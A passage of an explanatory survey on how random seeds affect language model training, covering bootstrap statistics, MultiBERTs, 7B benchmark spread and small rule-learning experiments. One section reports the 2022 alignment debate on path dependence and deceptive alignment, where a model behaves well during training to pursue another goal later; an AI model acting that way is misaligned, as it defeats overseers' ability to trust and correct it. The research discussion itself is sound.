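where σ²(seeds) is the variance of the three seed averages, σ²(items) is the variance of the four item averages, and σ²(rest) is what remains, such as seed B getting the difficult item 4 right when A does not. The square root gives a spread of 0.22. Resampling only the seeds would give 0.14, and so would resampling only the items, because each drops the other source of error and the remainder.

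To compare two recipes, the researcher computes the difference between their averages in each repetition. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign. When both versions of a model come from the same pretraining run, as with the extra training on swapped text, the researcher uses the same draw of seeds for both. A seed with an unusually strong bias then affects both averages, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. When the two recipes have separate pretraining runs, the researcher draws seeds separately for each, and only the effect of the shared test items cancels. If each pretraining run has several fine-tuned copies or classifiers, the method averages over them first, because five classifiers trained on one BERT still represent only one pretraining run.

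#### Why both kinds of resampling matter

The group used the method to find out whether pretraining on swapped text from scratch works better than adding it at the end. They pretrained 25 more models for two million steps, this time entirely on swapped text. The bias correlation was about 0.06 lower than in the models that saw such text only in the last 50,000 steps. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on what the researchers resampled:

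| Resampled | Difference in bias correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

The estimated difference is nearly the same in all three rows, and only its uncertainty changes. Holding the 60 occupations fixed tests only whether another 50 pretraining runs would show the same advantage on these occupations (p = 0.005). Holding the 50 models fixed tests whether these models would show it on other occupations (p = 0.053). A general claim about the two recipes has to hold for new runs and new occupations together. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, the three p-values imply standard errors of about 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06, so the first two are well below the full uncertainty.

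A researcher who had resampled only the seeds would have reported a clear benefit from 25 expensive pretraining runs. The full analysis leaves open whether pretraining from scratch on swapped text helps, though the best estimate still favors it. Adding occupations could be a cheaper way to remove most of the remaining doubt than pretraining more models.

The proof behind the Multi-Bootstrap covers scores that are simple averages over test items, such as accuracy, and assumes large numbers of both seeds and items. The authors conjecture that the method also works for many other scores. Their own bias results depend on this conjecture because they use a correlation, which is not a simple average.

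The method is also designed to estimate a recipe's average behavior, which can differ from the behavior of a model from a single training run. The average reduction of 0.162 is well established for these models and occupations, but a new run could still fall anywhere within the seed spread. A safety claim about the next run therefore needs an estimate of that spread, which even a precise average does not provide.

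### The 2022 debate over path dependence

The MultiBERTs differed in how they processed sentences and in how closely their outputs matched gender stereotypes. In 2022, researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, were discussing whether different training runs of a much more capable model might produce models with different goals.

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, published in August 2022, was about deceptively aligned models, which behave well during training because they are trying to look aligned so that they can pursue some other goal later. During training, such a model produces the same outputs as one that really has the intended goal, so both get the same training loss. Which one training produces must then depend on the inductive biases of the training process, meaning its tendency to favor some solutions over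 others that fit the data equally well. This is the underspecification problem that D'Amour and colleagues described, applied to a model's goals.

Hubinger admitted that researchers understand these biases poorly, so he worked through two cases. With high path dependence, "different training runs can converge to very different models", depending on what each happened to learn early on. Predicting the final model would then require following the order in which its abilities develop. With low path dependence, all runs with similar training setups end up at essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data. He leaned slightly toward low path dependence but thought both cases were plausible and that reality could lie in between. He also argued that training would tend to favor deceptive models in either case, which several readers disputed in the comments.

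#### The evidence on each side

As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited the 100 BERTs of McCoy and colleagues and the common experience in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, that one run succeeds and another with the same setup fails completely. The BERT result is limited evidence about whole training runs because only the fine-tuning seed varied. The MultiBERTs are more relevant because they differ in pretraining seed. Changing that seed adds further disagreement, but two separately pretrained models still give the same answer on 82% of the most difficult HANS pairs.

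Hubinger's first example of low path dependence was grokking, which occurs in small networks that learn arithmetic. Such a network fails on new problems for a long time, then suddenly settles on an exact method that solves them all. Whatever it did before that point no longer matters. A footnote to the talk adds that in this example the effect disappeared without weight decay, a common training technique that pulls weights toward zero. Arithmetic also has exact solutions, and it is less clear that there is one for predicting text or for deciding how a model should behave on sentences unlike any in its training data.

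He also cited Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with the much cruder procedure of repeatedly filling a network with random weights and keeping only the versions that happen to fit the training data. This procedure produces some functions more often than others. They found that gradient descent produces particular functions with roughly the same probabilities as the cruder procedure, which suggests that the route it takes through the possible weights has little effect of its own.

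Even if the optimizer's route has little effect, separate runs can still reach different models. Suppose that random sampling gives rule X in 60% of cases and rule Y in 40%, and that gradient descent does the same. The route then doesn't change the odds, yet two independent runs would follow different rules 48% of the time. Work of this kind could support the view that one can predict the range of outcomes without studying the details of training. But a developer can expect a second run to resemble the first only if nearly all the probability falls on one function.

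#### What "path dependence" covers

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (September 2022), Hebbar and Hubinger tried to make the idea precise enough to test. They defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training, and listed the separate claims that people tend to group under the term, including variation across seeds, sensitivity to small differences in the training recipe, the existence of a few distinct clusters of outcomes, and the survival of early-learned mechanisms into the final model. They suspected that these properties go together but had no proof, and described themselves as mostly agnostic about whether path dependence is high or low.

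A discussion under the post showed that training can easily have one of these properties without another. One reader offered to bet that most current architectures have practically no path dependence, since researchers can usually replicate each other's training results. Another accepted the bet and described a small network trained on toy data. A penalty on large weights, applied only for about the first 100 steps, led the network to draw a different boundary between its two classes than it drew with no penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. The first reader replied that they agreed about the facts but disagreed about what "path dependence" meant. Ordinary random seeds might nearly always lead to the same result even if a small deliberate change early in training could lead to a different one.

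Only the first reader's sense of path dependence matters for comparing pretraining seeds. If seeds rarely change the outcome, one run is a good guide to the next, even if an early intervention could have changed both. A third participant suggested a compromise that fits the BERT evidence well, in which path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for particular behaviors and internal representations.

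Either answer would have advantages and drawbacks. If path dependence is low, laboratories with similar recipes should get similarly aligned models, but if one of those models is deceptive, the others probably are too. If path dependence is high, a model's goals may change with the seed, but separate runs would be better checks on one another. Hebbar and Hubinger pointed out that with high path dependence, properties that appear early would tend to last, so researchers could examine a model halfway through training, while it was still relatively simple, and expect their findings to hold for the final version.

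This last argument assumes that runs that differ from each other are also each consistent over time. Hebbar and Hubinger noted that one property may occur without the other and did not settle how they are related. The clusters that Juneja and colleagues found give some support for a link, since models at the center of a cluster tended to stay in it.

#### Which parts were speculation

The experiments in this debate measured accuracy, learned functions and whether training succeeded. None of them measured goals, and BERT, which fills in hidden words, is a poor model for studying them. Inferring that runs may differ in their goals because they treat relative clauses differently was an argument by analogy, as was inferring that large models converge on one set of goals because small networks converge on one arithmetic method. Hebbar and Hubinger raised the question of whether goals and deceptiveness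 vary across seeds in more capable models, and hoped their post would encourage people to run experiments.

For large language models, *Speculation on Path-Dependance in Large Language Models* (2023) guessed that path dependence would be low to moderate in pretraining and moderate to high in reinforcement learning. The post's author had spent less than a day on the question and had never trained a language model. The reasoning for the second guess was more specific than the evidence for it. Pretraining runs all learn from the same fixed text, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers, so a chance pattern can reinforce itself. If the first few rewarded answers happen to use British spelling, training makes British spelling more common, more of the later rewarded answers then use it, and the habit grows although nobody intended to reward it.

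In July 2023, Robert Kirk, a PhD student at University College London, suggested that fine-tuned BERTs vary so much because Google stopped pretraining the original model too early. He called his inferences speculative and had written them up in about two hours. He drew on work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that a blend of two fine-tuned BERTs often has a higher loss than either model. They did not see this with RoBERTa, which was pretrained for much longer and on more data. Kirk thought that long pretraining makes one set of features clearly the most useful, so every fine-tuning run relies on it. After short pretraining, several sets look about equally useful, and which one a run relies on depends on the fine-tuning seed. He expected large language models to behave like BERT, because developers usually stop training them well before they have learned all they could from their data.

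The premise is plausible, because the models were still learning after one million steps, the length of BERT's original training. Sellam and colleagues compared five MultiBERTs at that point with the same five at two million steps and found that average accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.7% to 84.4% (p < 0.001). Two smaller tasks showed no clear change.

The conclusion has less support. RoBERTa's pretraining differed from BERT's in both length and amount of data, so comparing the two models can't show which difference mattered. Zhou and colleagues also did not find RoBERTa consistently more stable than BERT on HANS, relative to MNLI. And the MultiBERTs, trained on up to six times as many tokens as the original BERT, still disagreed on nearly 12% of the difficult HANS pairs when only the fine-tuning seed differed. These figures don't directly refute the conclusion, because they don't show how much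 the same models would have disagreed after shorter training.

Kirk's conjecture is also about fine-tuning, and it could be right even if longer pretraining did nothing to bring separately pretrained models together. Researchers could test both possibilities with the 140 intermediate checkpoints of the MultiBERTs. They could fine-tune the five runs at several stages of pretraining and compare agreement on HANS within and between pretraining seeds, keeping the data and model size fixed. For models that write text, a participant in the 2022 discussion proposed a similar test with ten GPT-2 models that a Stanford group had trained from different seeds, five at each of two sizes. The test would compare the probabilities the models assign to the same next tokens, then check whether abilities that only one model had halfway through training had appeared in the others by the end.

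## 2024: Ten 7B models and the spread of benchmark scores

Researchers had to fine-tune BERT before nearly every test, so its scores depended on two seeds, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning. They can test text-generating models without fine-tuning by putting a question in the prompt, often after a few solved examples, and reading the answer. Differences between two runs on such a test come almost entirely from pretraining, although the score also depends on the wording of the prompt.

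The ten GPT-2 models from the 2022 discussion were an early multi-seed release of this kind. The Stanford group trained them in 2021, five with about 125 million weights and five with about 355 million, and published hundreds of checkpoints from each run. Other researchers could then compare separately pretrained text generators without doing the pretraining themselves. But GPT-2 models of this size score close to chance on exam questions and write almost no working code, so researchers can't use them to measure how much the seed affects scores on harder benchmarks.

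### Ten runs with different starting weights

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied models about twenty times larger. They wanted to know how big a benchmark gain must be before a developer can credit it to a better recipe rather than a lucky seed. They trained ten models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B, an open Meta model with about seven billion weights. The ten runs used the same 210 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The group saved a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens, 21 per run, and tested each checkpoint on 13 benchmarks.

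The table shows the results for four of these. The means are for the finished models. Madaan and colleagues give two versions of the seed spread, one averaged over all 21 checkpoints and one for the final checkpoint alone. The last column shows the error from using a finite test, computed from the mean and the number of questions. All columns after the number of questions are in percentage points.

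| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Seed spread, average over training | Seed spread, final checkpoint | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest continuation) | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| TriviaQA (answer a trivia question) | 11,313 | 42.69 | 0.45 | – | 0.47 |
| HumanEval (write a short program) | 164 | 11.89 | 1.11 | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| MMLU (exam questions with four options) | 14,042 | 25.86 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

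On HellaSwag, the spread was 0.12 points, so the best and worst of the ten finished models were probably only about 0.4 points apart. The spread on HumanEval was much larger, at 1.75 points, but the test has only 164 problems, so this is a difference of about three problems. The average model solved between 19 and 20.

Madaan and colleagues observed that the spread stayed fairly constant as scores rose, and suggested that their figures might also hold for longer training. The final-checkpoint figure is below the average for HellaSwag and above it for HumanEval, but ten runs are too few to tell whether either difference is real. If scores are normally distributed, the true spread could be 0.7 to 1.8 times an estimate from ten runs.

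### Seed spread and sampling error

The sampling error in the table is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of questions a model gets right and N is the number of questions. It estimates how much one model's score would vary if the test used different questions of the same kind. The seed spread estimates how much the score would vary on the same questions if training started from different random weights. The Multi-Bootstrap accounts for both kinds of variation.

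The seed spread is more useful for a developer comparing two data mixtures on the same questions. The difference between two single runs varies by √2 times the spread, or about 0.3 points on HellaSwag using the average over training. A one-point gain there is much larger than starting weights are likely to produce. On HumanEval, the difference varies by 1.6 to 2.5 points, so a two-point gain could easily be due to chance.

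Madaan and colleagues found that the seed spread was generally much smaller than the 95% confidence interval for a single model. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the seed spread is one standard deviation, while the interval extends nearly two standard errors on either side of the score. On TriviaQA, the seed spread is almost equal to one standard error.

A seed spread below the sampling error is also weak evidence of convergence. Suppose each question has its own probability that a new run will get it right, and a run's results on different questions are independent. The seed spread then can't exceed the sampling error, however many answers change from run to run, because gains and losses on separate questions largely cancel. Under the same assumptions, the share of questions that exactly one of two runs gets right is 2Ns², where N is the number of questions and s is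 the seed spread as a fraction. For HellaSwag this is about 9% with the average spread and 3% with the final one, so two models with nearly the same total could differ on hundreds of questions. Later work on fifty Pythia runs directly measured agreement on individual questions.

### Why MMLU says nothing about convergence here

The ten models averaged 25.86% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. Their scores were similar because all ten were close to guessing. The models could have learned very different things about law or chemistry and still scored about the same, since the test was not yet measuring what they knew.

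Ten models that guessed at random would have a seed spread of 0.37 points. The observed spread was a little larger, possibly because models that can't answer tend to favor one of the letters A to D, so their scores depend on how often that letter is correct. The extra spread would then reflect differences in letter preference rather than in knowledge.

The same ten models scored much higher when Madaan and colleagues changed the question format. In the standard format, the prompt lists four lettered options, and the researcher checks which letter the model gives the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt leaves out the list, and the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. With cloze, the average rose to 37.47%, and the seed spread fell to 0.22 points over training and 0.12 at the end. Cloze scores also rose steadily during training,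 with a rank correlation of 0.95 between a checkpoint's position in the run and its score, compared with 0.09 for the standard format.

The cloze result shows that the models had learned some of the material and their totals were close. The standard format becomes informative later in training. When the group trained a 13B model for longer, its standard MMLU score jumped after about 800 billion tokens and overtook its cloze score. If the seed affects the timing of such a jump, two runs could differ by many points for a while, even if they had learned about the same amount. The ten 7B runs ended at 210 billion tokens, too early to test this.

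### Probabilities vary less than scores

Madaan and colleagues also computed each model's loss on correct HumanEval solutions. The spread of this loss at the final checkpoint was less than 1% of its mean, while the spread of the usual score, the share of problems solved, was about 15% of its mean. The ten models assigned almost the same probability to correct code, but the number of problems they solved differed by several. A single wrong token can break a program, so a small difference in probability can decide whether a solution passes or fails.

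The group summarized such comparisons with a signal-to-noise ratio, the mean divided by the spread across seeds. The ratio was higher for probabilities or losses than for ordinary scores on every benchmark where the group compared them. It helps in choosing a sensitive measure, but a high value does not show that models have learned the same thing. Standard MMLU, for example, has a ratio of 52 even though the models score at chance, because the 25 points from guessing count as signal.

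### Larger swings among 1.3B models

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, described benchmark scores at a smaller scale as too noisy for many comparisons between architectures. He trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, a common size for academic experiments, and trained a Llama model with eight different seeds. Its scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Scores on the other tests of this kind varied by 1 to 3 points.

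The swings were larger when the models had to generate an answer. They reached 9 points on FDA and 8 points on SWDE, two tests of finding information in a document, and 3 to 5 points on the others. Allen-Zhu reports that the same held when he fixed the data order and varied only the starting weights, so the fixed data order in the 7B experiment can't explain the larger swings.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because Madaan and colleagues report a standard deviation, whereas Allen-Zhu reports the largest swings. If a swing is the gap between the best and worst of eight runs, it should be about 2.85 times the standard deviation for normally distributed scores. The 7B spreads then correspond to swings of about 0.6 points on HellaSwag, 1.2 on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), 1.6 on SIQA (social situations) and 2.3 on ARC-Challenge (school science). Allen-Zhu found swings of 1 to 3 points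 on a group of tests that includes these four. Only HellaSwag falls clearly below that range.

The largest swings are on LAMBADA, BoolQ, FDA and SWDE, which were not among the 7B study's 13 benchmarks, so its results can't be used to check those figures. Both studies include the question sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the 1.3B models seem to vary more on them. The 7B spreads correspond to swings of 1.3 and 1.7 points, compared with 3 to 5 points in Allen-Zhu's study. But his versions of these tests provide a passage, so a model can score well by finding the answer there instead of recalling it from pretraining.

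The LAMBADA scores vary too much to be explained by chance acting independently on each passage. The four-point gap between the highest and lowest of eight runs implies a standard deviation across seeds of about 1.4 points, while independent chance on roughly 5,000 passages could produce at most 0.7. The runs must have differed on many passages together, much as fine-tuned BERTs differed on whole categories of HANS.

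The rest of the gap between the two studies could come from model size, the amount or kind of data, the testing method, or a mixture of these. Training length relative to size does not explain it in any simple way, since the 1.3B models saw about 77 tokens per parameter and the 7B models 30. On tasks that both studies tested in similar form, the results are mostly compatible. However, a small spread on HellaSwag is no reason to expect a small spread on tasks that require finding facts in a document.

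Allen-Zhu concludes that only differences larger than these swings are meaningful. This rule is sensible when each architecture has a single run. With several runs of each, a researcher can establish a smaller average difference, but still couldn't use it to predict which of two new runs will score higher.

### Starting weights, data order and hardware

In the 1.3B experiment, changing only the starting weights produced swings about as large as changing both the starting weights and the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found a similar result for loss.

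The effects of the two sources are therefore not additive. If changing the starting weights alone gave 90% of the full seed spread, and changing the data order alone did the same, each source would account for 81% of the total variance, which is the square of the spread, and together they would account for 162%. A more plausible explanation is that training amplifies an early difference from either source until the runs are about as far apart as the recipe allows, so a second difference adds little. If so, the ten 7B models probably show most of the spread they would have shown if their data orders had also differed, though nobody has checked this at 7B.

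*Variance-Adaptive Muon* (Li, Fan and Li, 2026) provides a rare measurement of how much pretraining runs vary when the seed is the same. While comparing optimizers, Li and colleagues repeated eight runs with the same data, settings and nominal seed, using models with 125 million to 720 million weights. The final losses of the original and repeated runs differed by 0.0001 to 0.0029, and typically by about 0.0008. Li and colleagues do not name a cause, but rounding differences on the graphics processors are the obvious candidate.

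Even these small differences could affect conclusions about the optimizers. In the first run of the 720M model, one of the two new methods had a loss 0.0013 lower than the other's. In the repeated run, with the same seed, data and code, its loss was 0.0018 higher. Neither result is strong evidence of which method is better.

Changing the seed seems to affect the final loss more than rerunning with the same seed. Li and colleagues also trained a 130M model with eight different seeds for each of six optimizers. Based on their confidence intervals, the final loss had a spread of about 0.003 to 0.004 across seeds for the two new methods, while the eight repeated runs imply a spread of about 0.0009 with the same seed. The comparison is rough because the repeated runs used other models and data and trained on many more tokens. After a fifth of the training, the spread across seeds was larger, between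 0.006 and 0.012 for the six optimizers. Since losses grow closer during training, longer runs with different seeds might also have ended closer together.

Rounding therefore seems to matter less for the final loss of language models than Summers and Dinneen's results on small networks suggest. Li and colleagues did not compare the repeated runs on individual questions, so their results do not show how much rounding changes a model's answers. A direct comparison would require training one model several times with new starting weights, several times with a new data order and several times with nothing changed, then giving all the resulting models the same tests.

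### More recipes and a check at 3B

Most multi-seed experiments use one data recipe, so they can't show whether the spread across seeds depends on the data. DataDecide, a collection of models the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, includes 75 models with one billion parameters, covering 25 data recipes with three seeds each. Each was trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The institute built the collection to test whether small experiments can predict which dataset will produce the best larger model, and the three seeds show whether a dataset's advantage persists when training is repeated.

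Three runs are too few to estimate the seed spread of any single recipe, because the true value could be anywhere from half to about six times the estimate. If the spread is similar for all 25 recipes, combining them narrows this range to between 0.84 and 1.24 times the estimate. DataDecide's runs can then provide a more precise estimate of the typical spread at 1B than ten runs can at 7B, but they can't reliably show which datasets make the seed matter more.

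*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the training of a larger model, though with only three seeds. The study tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, improves later pretraining. Most of its experiments used one run per setting. The most important experiment trained a model with three billion weights on 21 billion tokens, with and without the warm-up, from three seeds that changed both the starting weights and the data order. A single run without the warm-up took about 1,100 GPU hours, which helps explain why multi-seed studies of this size are rare.

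Without the warm-up, the three seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on ten ordinary benchmarks. Their scores on BLiMP were further apart, at 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3. BLiMP is a grammar test in which a model should give the higher probability to the correct sentence of a pair. On one part of it, about words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context, the models scored 58.5, 66.1 and 66.5, a range of eight points compared with half a point for the ordinary benchmark averages.

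Some of that gap may be temporary, because this part of BLiMP also varied by several points between checkpoints of the same run. Each score is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training, which removes some of this noise, so the ordinary benchmark scores are probably a little more stable than single-checkpoint scores would be. With three seeds, one unusual run is also enough to create a gap.

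The warm-up had a more consistent effect on the average across the ten benchmarks than on grammar. It raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the three seeds, several times the difference between the baseline runs. Its effect on BLiMP was −0.3, 0.1 and 0.9 points, so a researcher with only one seed could have reported either a small loss or a small gain. Yamaguchi and colleagues treat the gain in the average as reliable and find no consistent benefit for grammar.

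The ten 7B models appear to be the largest published multi-seed pretraining experiment, both in model size and in total compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training them took about 9 × 10²² operations, roughly twice as many as the 75 DataDecide 1B models took together. DataDecide has many more runs and more training tokens in total, and the MultiBERTs have more seeds for a single recipe. Each 7B model was trained on 210 billion tokens, about a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 2 7B itself, so the experiment measures the spread among models at an early stage of a normal training run.

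## 2024–2025: Runs that learn different rules from the same data

Web text contains more patterns than anyone can list, so when two runs answer a benchmark question differently, researchers usually can't tell which rule each one followed. In controlled experiments, they write training text in which two rules fit every example, then test the trained model on new inputs for which the rules give different answers. Training takes so little compute that they can repeat it with 50 or even 250 seeds. Most of these models start from random weights and go through only one stage of training, so their seeds are pretraining seeds, although the "pretraining" covers only a tiny artificial language.

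### Two ways to form a question

The best-studied task is turning an English statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does", to the front. A model can learn to move the first auxiliary in the sentence or the one that belongs to the main clause. Both rules turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" They differ when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary:

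| | |
|---|---|
| Statement | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. |
| Main-clause rule | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| First-auxiliary rule | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |

Only the main-clause rule gives correct English. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) left all questions of this kind out of the training set and tested the models on them. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, with 100 seeds for each variant.

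In one variant, a simple recurrent network with attention, the median model reproduced nearly all familiar sentences correctly. The share of new questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across seeds, which set both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Seeds mattered less for LSTMs, another kind of recurrent network. Their median share was 0.05 or less, so at least half of those runs almost always followed the first-auxiliary rule.

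Early results also suggested that Transformers learn the first-auxiliary rule. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported a strong bias toward rules based on word order. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) recounts later work which found that Transformers start using the main-clause rule if training continues long after they fit the training data perfectly.

### Which sentences favor which rule

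Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the outcome to the statements in the training data, which the model only had to repeat. Each training set contained 50,000 of these statements and 50,000 questions. The researchers kept the questions fixed, varied the statements, and trained a six-layer Transformer from 50 seeds on each version.

Some of the statements were center-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn example above. Others were right-branching, with the extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." The model learns to predict every word of these sentences. In a right-branching statement, the word just before an auxiliary is enough to predict whether it will be "do" or "does", but in a center-embedded one the model has to connect the subject with an auxiliary several words later. Qin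 and colleagues argue that tracking the clause structure is the more efficient way to do this, and that the model then also uses clause structure to form questions. The repeated statements never show how to form a question, so both rules still fit all the training data.

| Center-embedded share of the statements | Result on the new questions |
|---|---|
| 100% | Strong preference for the main-clause rule |
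| 99% | Main-clause rule clearly less likely |
| 90% | Runs that settle split between 0% and 100% accuracy |
| 1% | 0% accuracy in all runs (first-auxiliary rule) |
| 0% | About 25% accuracy, the level of guessing |

The seed matters most when the training set contains a substantial amount of both kinds of statement. At 1%, the runs agree but are all wrong. In the last row, removing the final 500 center-embedded statements unexpectedly leaves models that follow neither rule.

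#### Runs that settle on neither rule

Some runs never settled. Their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect while their accuracy on the new ones swung up and down until the end of training. Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and measured the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/T) · Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Over 150 checkpoints, a run that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% has a value of about 0.007, and a run that jumps between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint has a value of 0.6. Every run with a low value ended near 0% or 100%. Runs that ended in between were mostly still changing, so their final scores depend as much on when training stopped as on the seed. Mixed training sets produced more of these runs.

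These results are a problem for Hebbar and Hubinger's suggestion that, where path dependence is high, researchers could examine a model halfway through training. The mixtures that made seeds disagree also made single runs unstable. On the original question dataset, all runs followed the first-auxiliary rule when the training loss stopped falling, but many stopped following it later. Researchers who examined the runs at that point would have found perfect agreement between seeds and made the wrong prediction for many of the final models.

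#### Variety of sentence structures

The number of different sentence structures also affects what the models learn. Qin and colleagues kept all 50,000 statements center-embedded but varied the number of grammatical patterns, filling each pattern with different words. With fewer than five patterns, training was stable, but the models applied the main-clause rule only to structures they had seen or closely related ones. With 5 to 20 patterns, accuracy swung during training and the seeds disagreed. With 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on the main-clause rule.

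The same three stages appeared when 99% of the statements were right-branching and only the structures of the remaining 1% varied, except that the runs with the most varied data settled on the incorrect first-auxiliary rule. In both cases, more varied data led the runs to agree on a rule.

### Brackets, starting weights and data order

A second task gave similar results. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is balanced. A model can count the opening and closing brackets, or it can check that they nest properly. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but do not nest. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the omitted strings, about half settled either at or below 20% accuracy, consistent with counting,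 or at or above 80%, consistent with checking nesting. The rest did not settle in either range.

The 270 models also differed in depth, width and weight decay, so the seed did not cause all of this variety. But with some combinations of these settings, the seed made a large difference. Among 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 12 counted brackets and 18 judged the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, a shortcut that none of them used on familiar strings. All the one-layer models trained with weight decay counted brackets.

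Each recipe had five seeds for the starting weights and three for the data order. The two kinds of seed had effects of similar size, and changing just one could move accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 points. This fits Allen-Zhu's results for 1.3B models.

Li and colleagues could often tell which rule a model followed without testing it on unfamiliar strings. In the two- and three-layer models, they looked for an attention head (a component that selects which earlier symbols the model uses) that responded to brackets closed too early. Of the models with such a head, 96% followed the nesting rule more often than not, though 32% of the models that did so had no such head. Pretraining loss was not nearly as useful to Yang and Park for finding their good runs. Li and colleagues' method requires knowing in advance which rules are possible and what each would look like inside the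 network.

### When scores form two groups

If some runs learn a rule and others don't, their scores cluster around two values instead of one. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used this pattern in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* to reinterpret emergent capabilities, abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Researchers usually train only one model per size, and Zhao and colleagues argue that a gradual change in the share of runs that succeed can then look like a sudden jump between two sizes.

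Invented scores show how this works. Suppose that a successful run scores 90 and a failed one scores 5, and that a laboratory trains ten runs at each of four sizes:

| Model size | Successful runs | Mean | Median | Chance that two new runs land in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 of 10 | 13.5 | 5 | 82% |
| Medium | 4 of 10 | 39 | 5 | 52% |
| Large | 6 of 10 | 56 | 90 | 52% |
| Very large | 9 of 10 | 81.5 | 90 | 82% |

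The mean rises smoothly with model size, but no run scores near the large models' mean of 56. Ten runs that all scored between 50 and 62 could have the same mean and be far more alike. The median jumps from 5 to 90 between the medium and large sizes, although only two more runs in ten succeed. A laboratory with one run per size might see scores of 5, 5, 90 and 90 and report a breakthrough, or see 5, 90, 5 and 90 and report only noise.

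#### Addition and counting

In the real experiment closest to this table, Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed a high group and a low group. As models grew, the most common score jumped, while the mean and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually. High scores first appeared abruptly, when depth increased from two layers to three. The researchers attribute this to the models reaching the minimum capacity for the task.

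Below the minimum size, seeds agree because every run fails. Just above it, some runs succeed and others fail, and seeds agree again only if nearly all runs succeed. On addition, some runs still failed at the largest sizes, but on a counting task with 250 seeds per size, the group of failing runs disappeared. Over a range of sizes on the counting task, wider models did worse on average because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving with width.

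Counting an answer as correct only if every digit is right may exaggerate the gap between the two groups of runs, but it doesn't explain why there are two. If digits were independent, a model with 90% accuracy per digit would get about 1% of forty-digit answers right, compared with 45% at 98% accuracy and 82% at 99.5%. Modest differences between runs could therefore look like success and failure. But when Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer, the two groups remained.

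Zhao and colleagues also trained 80 seeds per setting on the question task. When 90% of the statements were center-embedded, three-layer models formed a single group around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The six-layer models applied their rules more consistently and disagreed with each other more. Qin and colleagues had seen two clear groups only after excluding unstable runs. Zhao and colleagues trained for twice as many steps, which may have given more runs time to stabilize.

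#### A partial test with Qwen

The ten 7B runs ended before the jump in standard MMLU scores, and repeating a longer run 80 times would be far too expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead started from Qwen2.5, a family of models released by Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then continued training on a mix of news text and MMLU questions.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one group that scored near 0% and another that scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored in the higher range. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model already scored around or above 25% when the mixture contained 10% MMLU questions. With that same mixture, the smaller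 model's losses on MMLU answers also formed separate groups, while the distribution of its ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak.

This is limited evidence about pretraining seeds because all the copies of each model shared the same pretrained lower layers, and the two groups differed mostly in whether they had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. It shows that copies of a model already trained on varied text can split into two groups, but not how often full pretraining runs do so.

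### Data diversity and rule learning in 2026

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) examined data diversity more closely. Each prompt shows arbitrary tokens in an ABA or ABB pattern, then the first two tokens of a new example, which the model must complete with the same pattern. They trained Transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch and varied the number of examples, the vocabulary, the number of patterns, and how often tokens had a fixed role.

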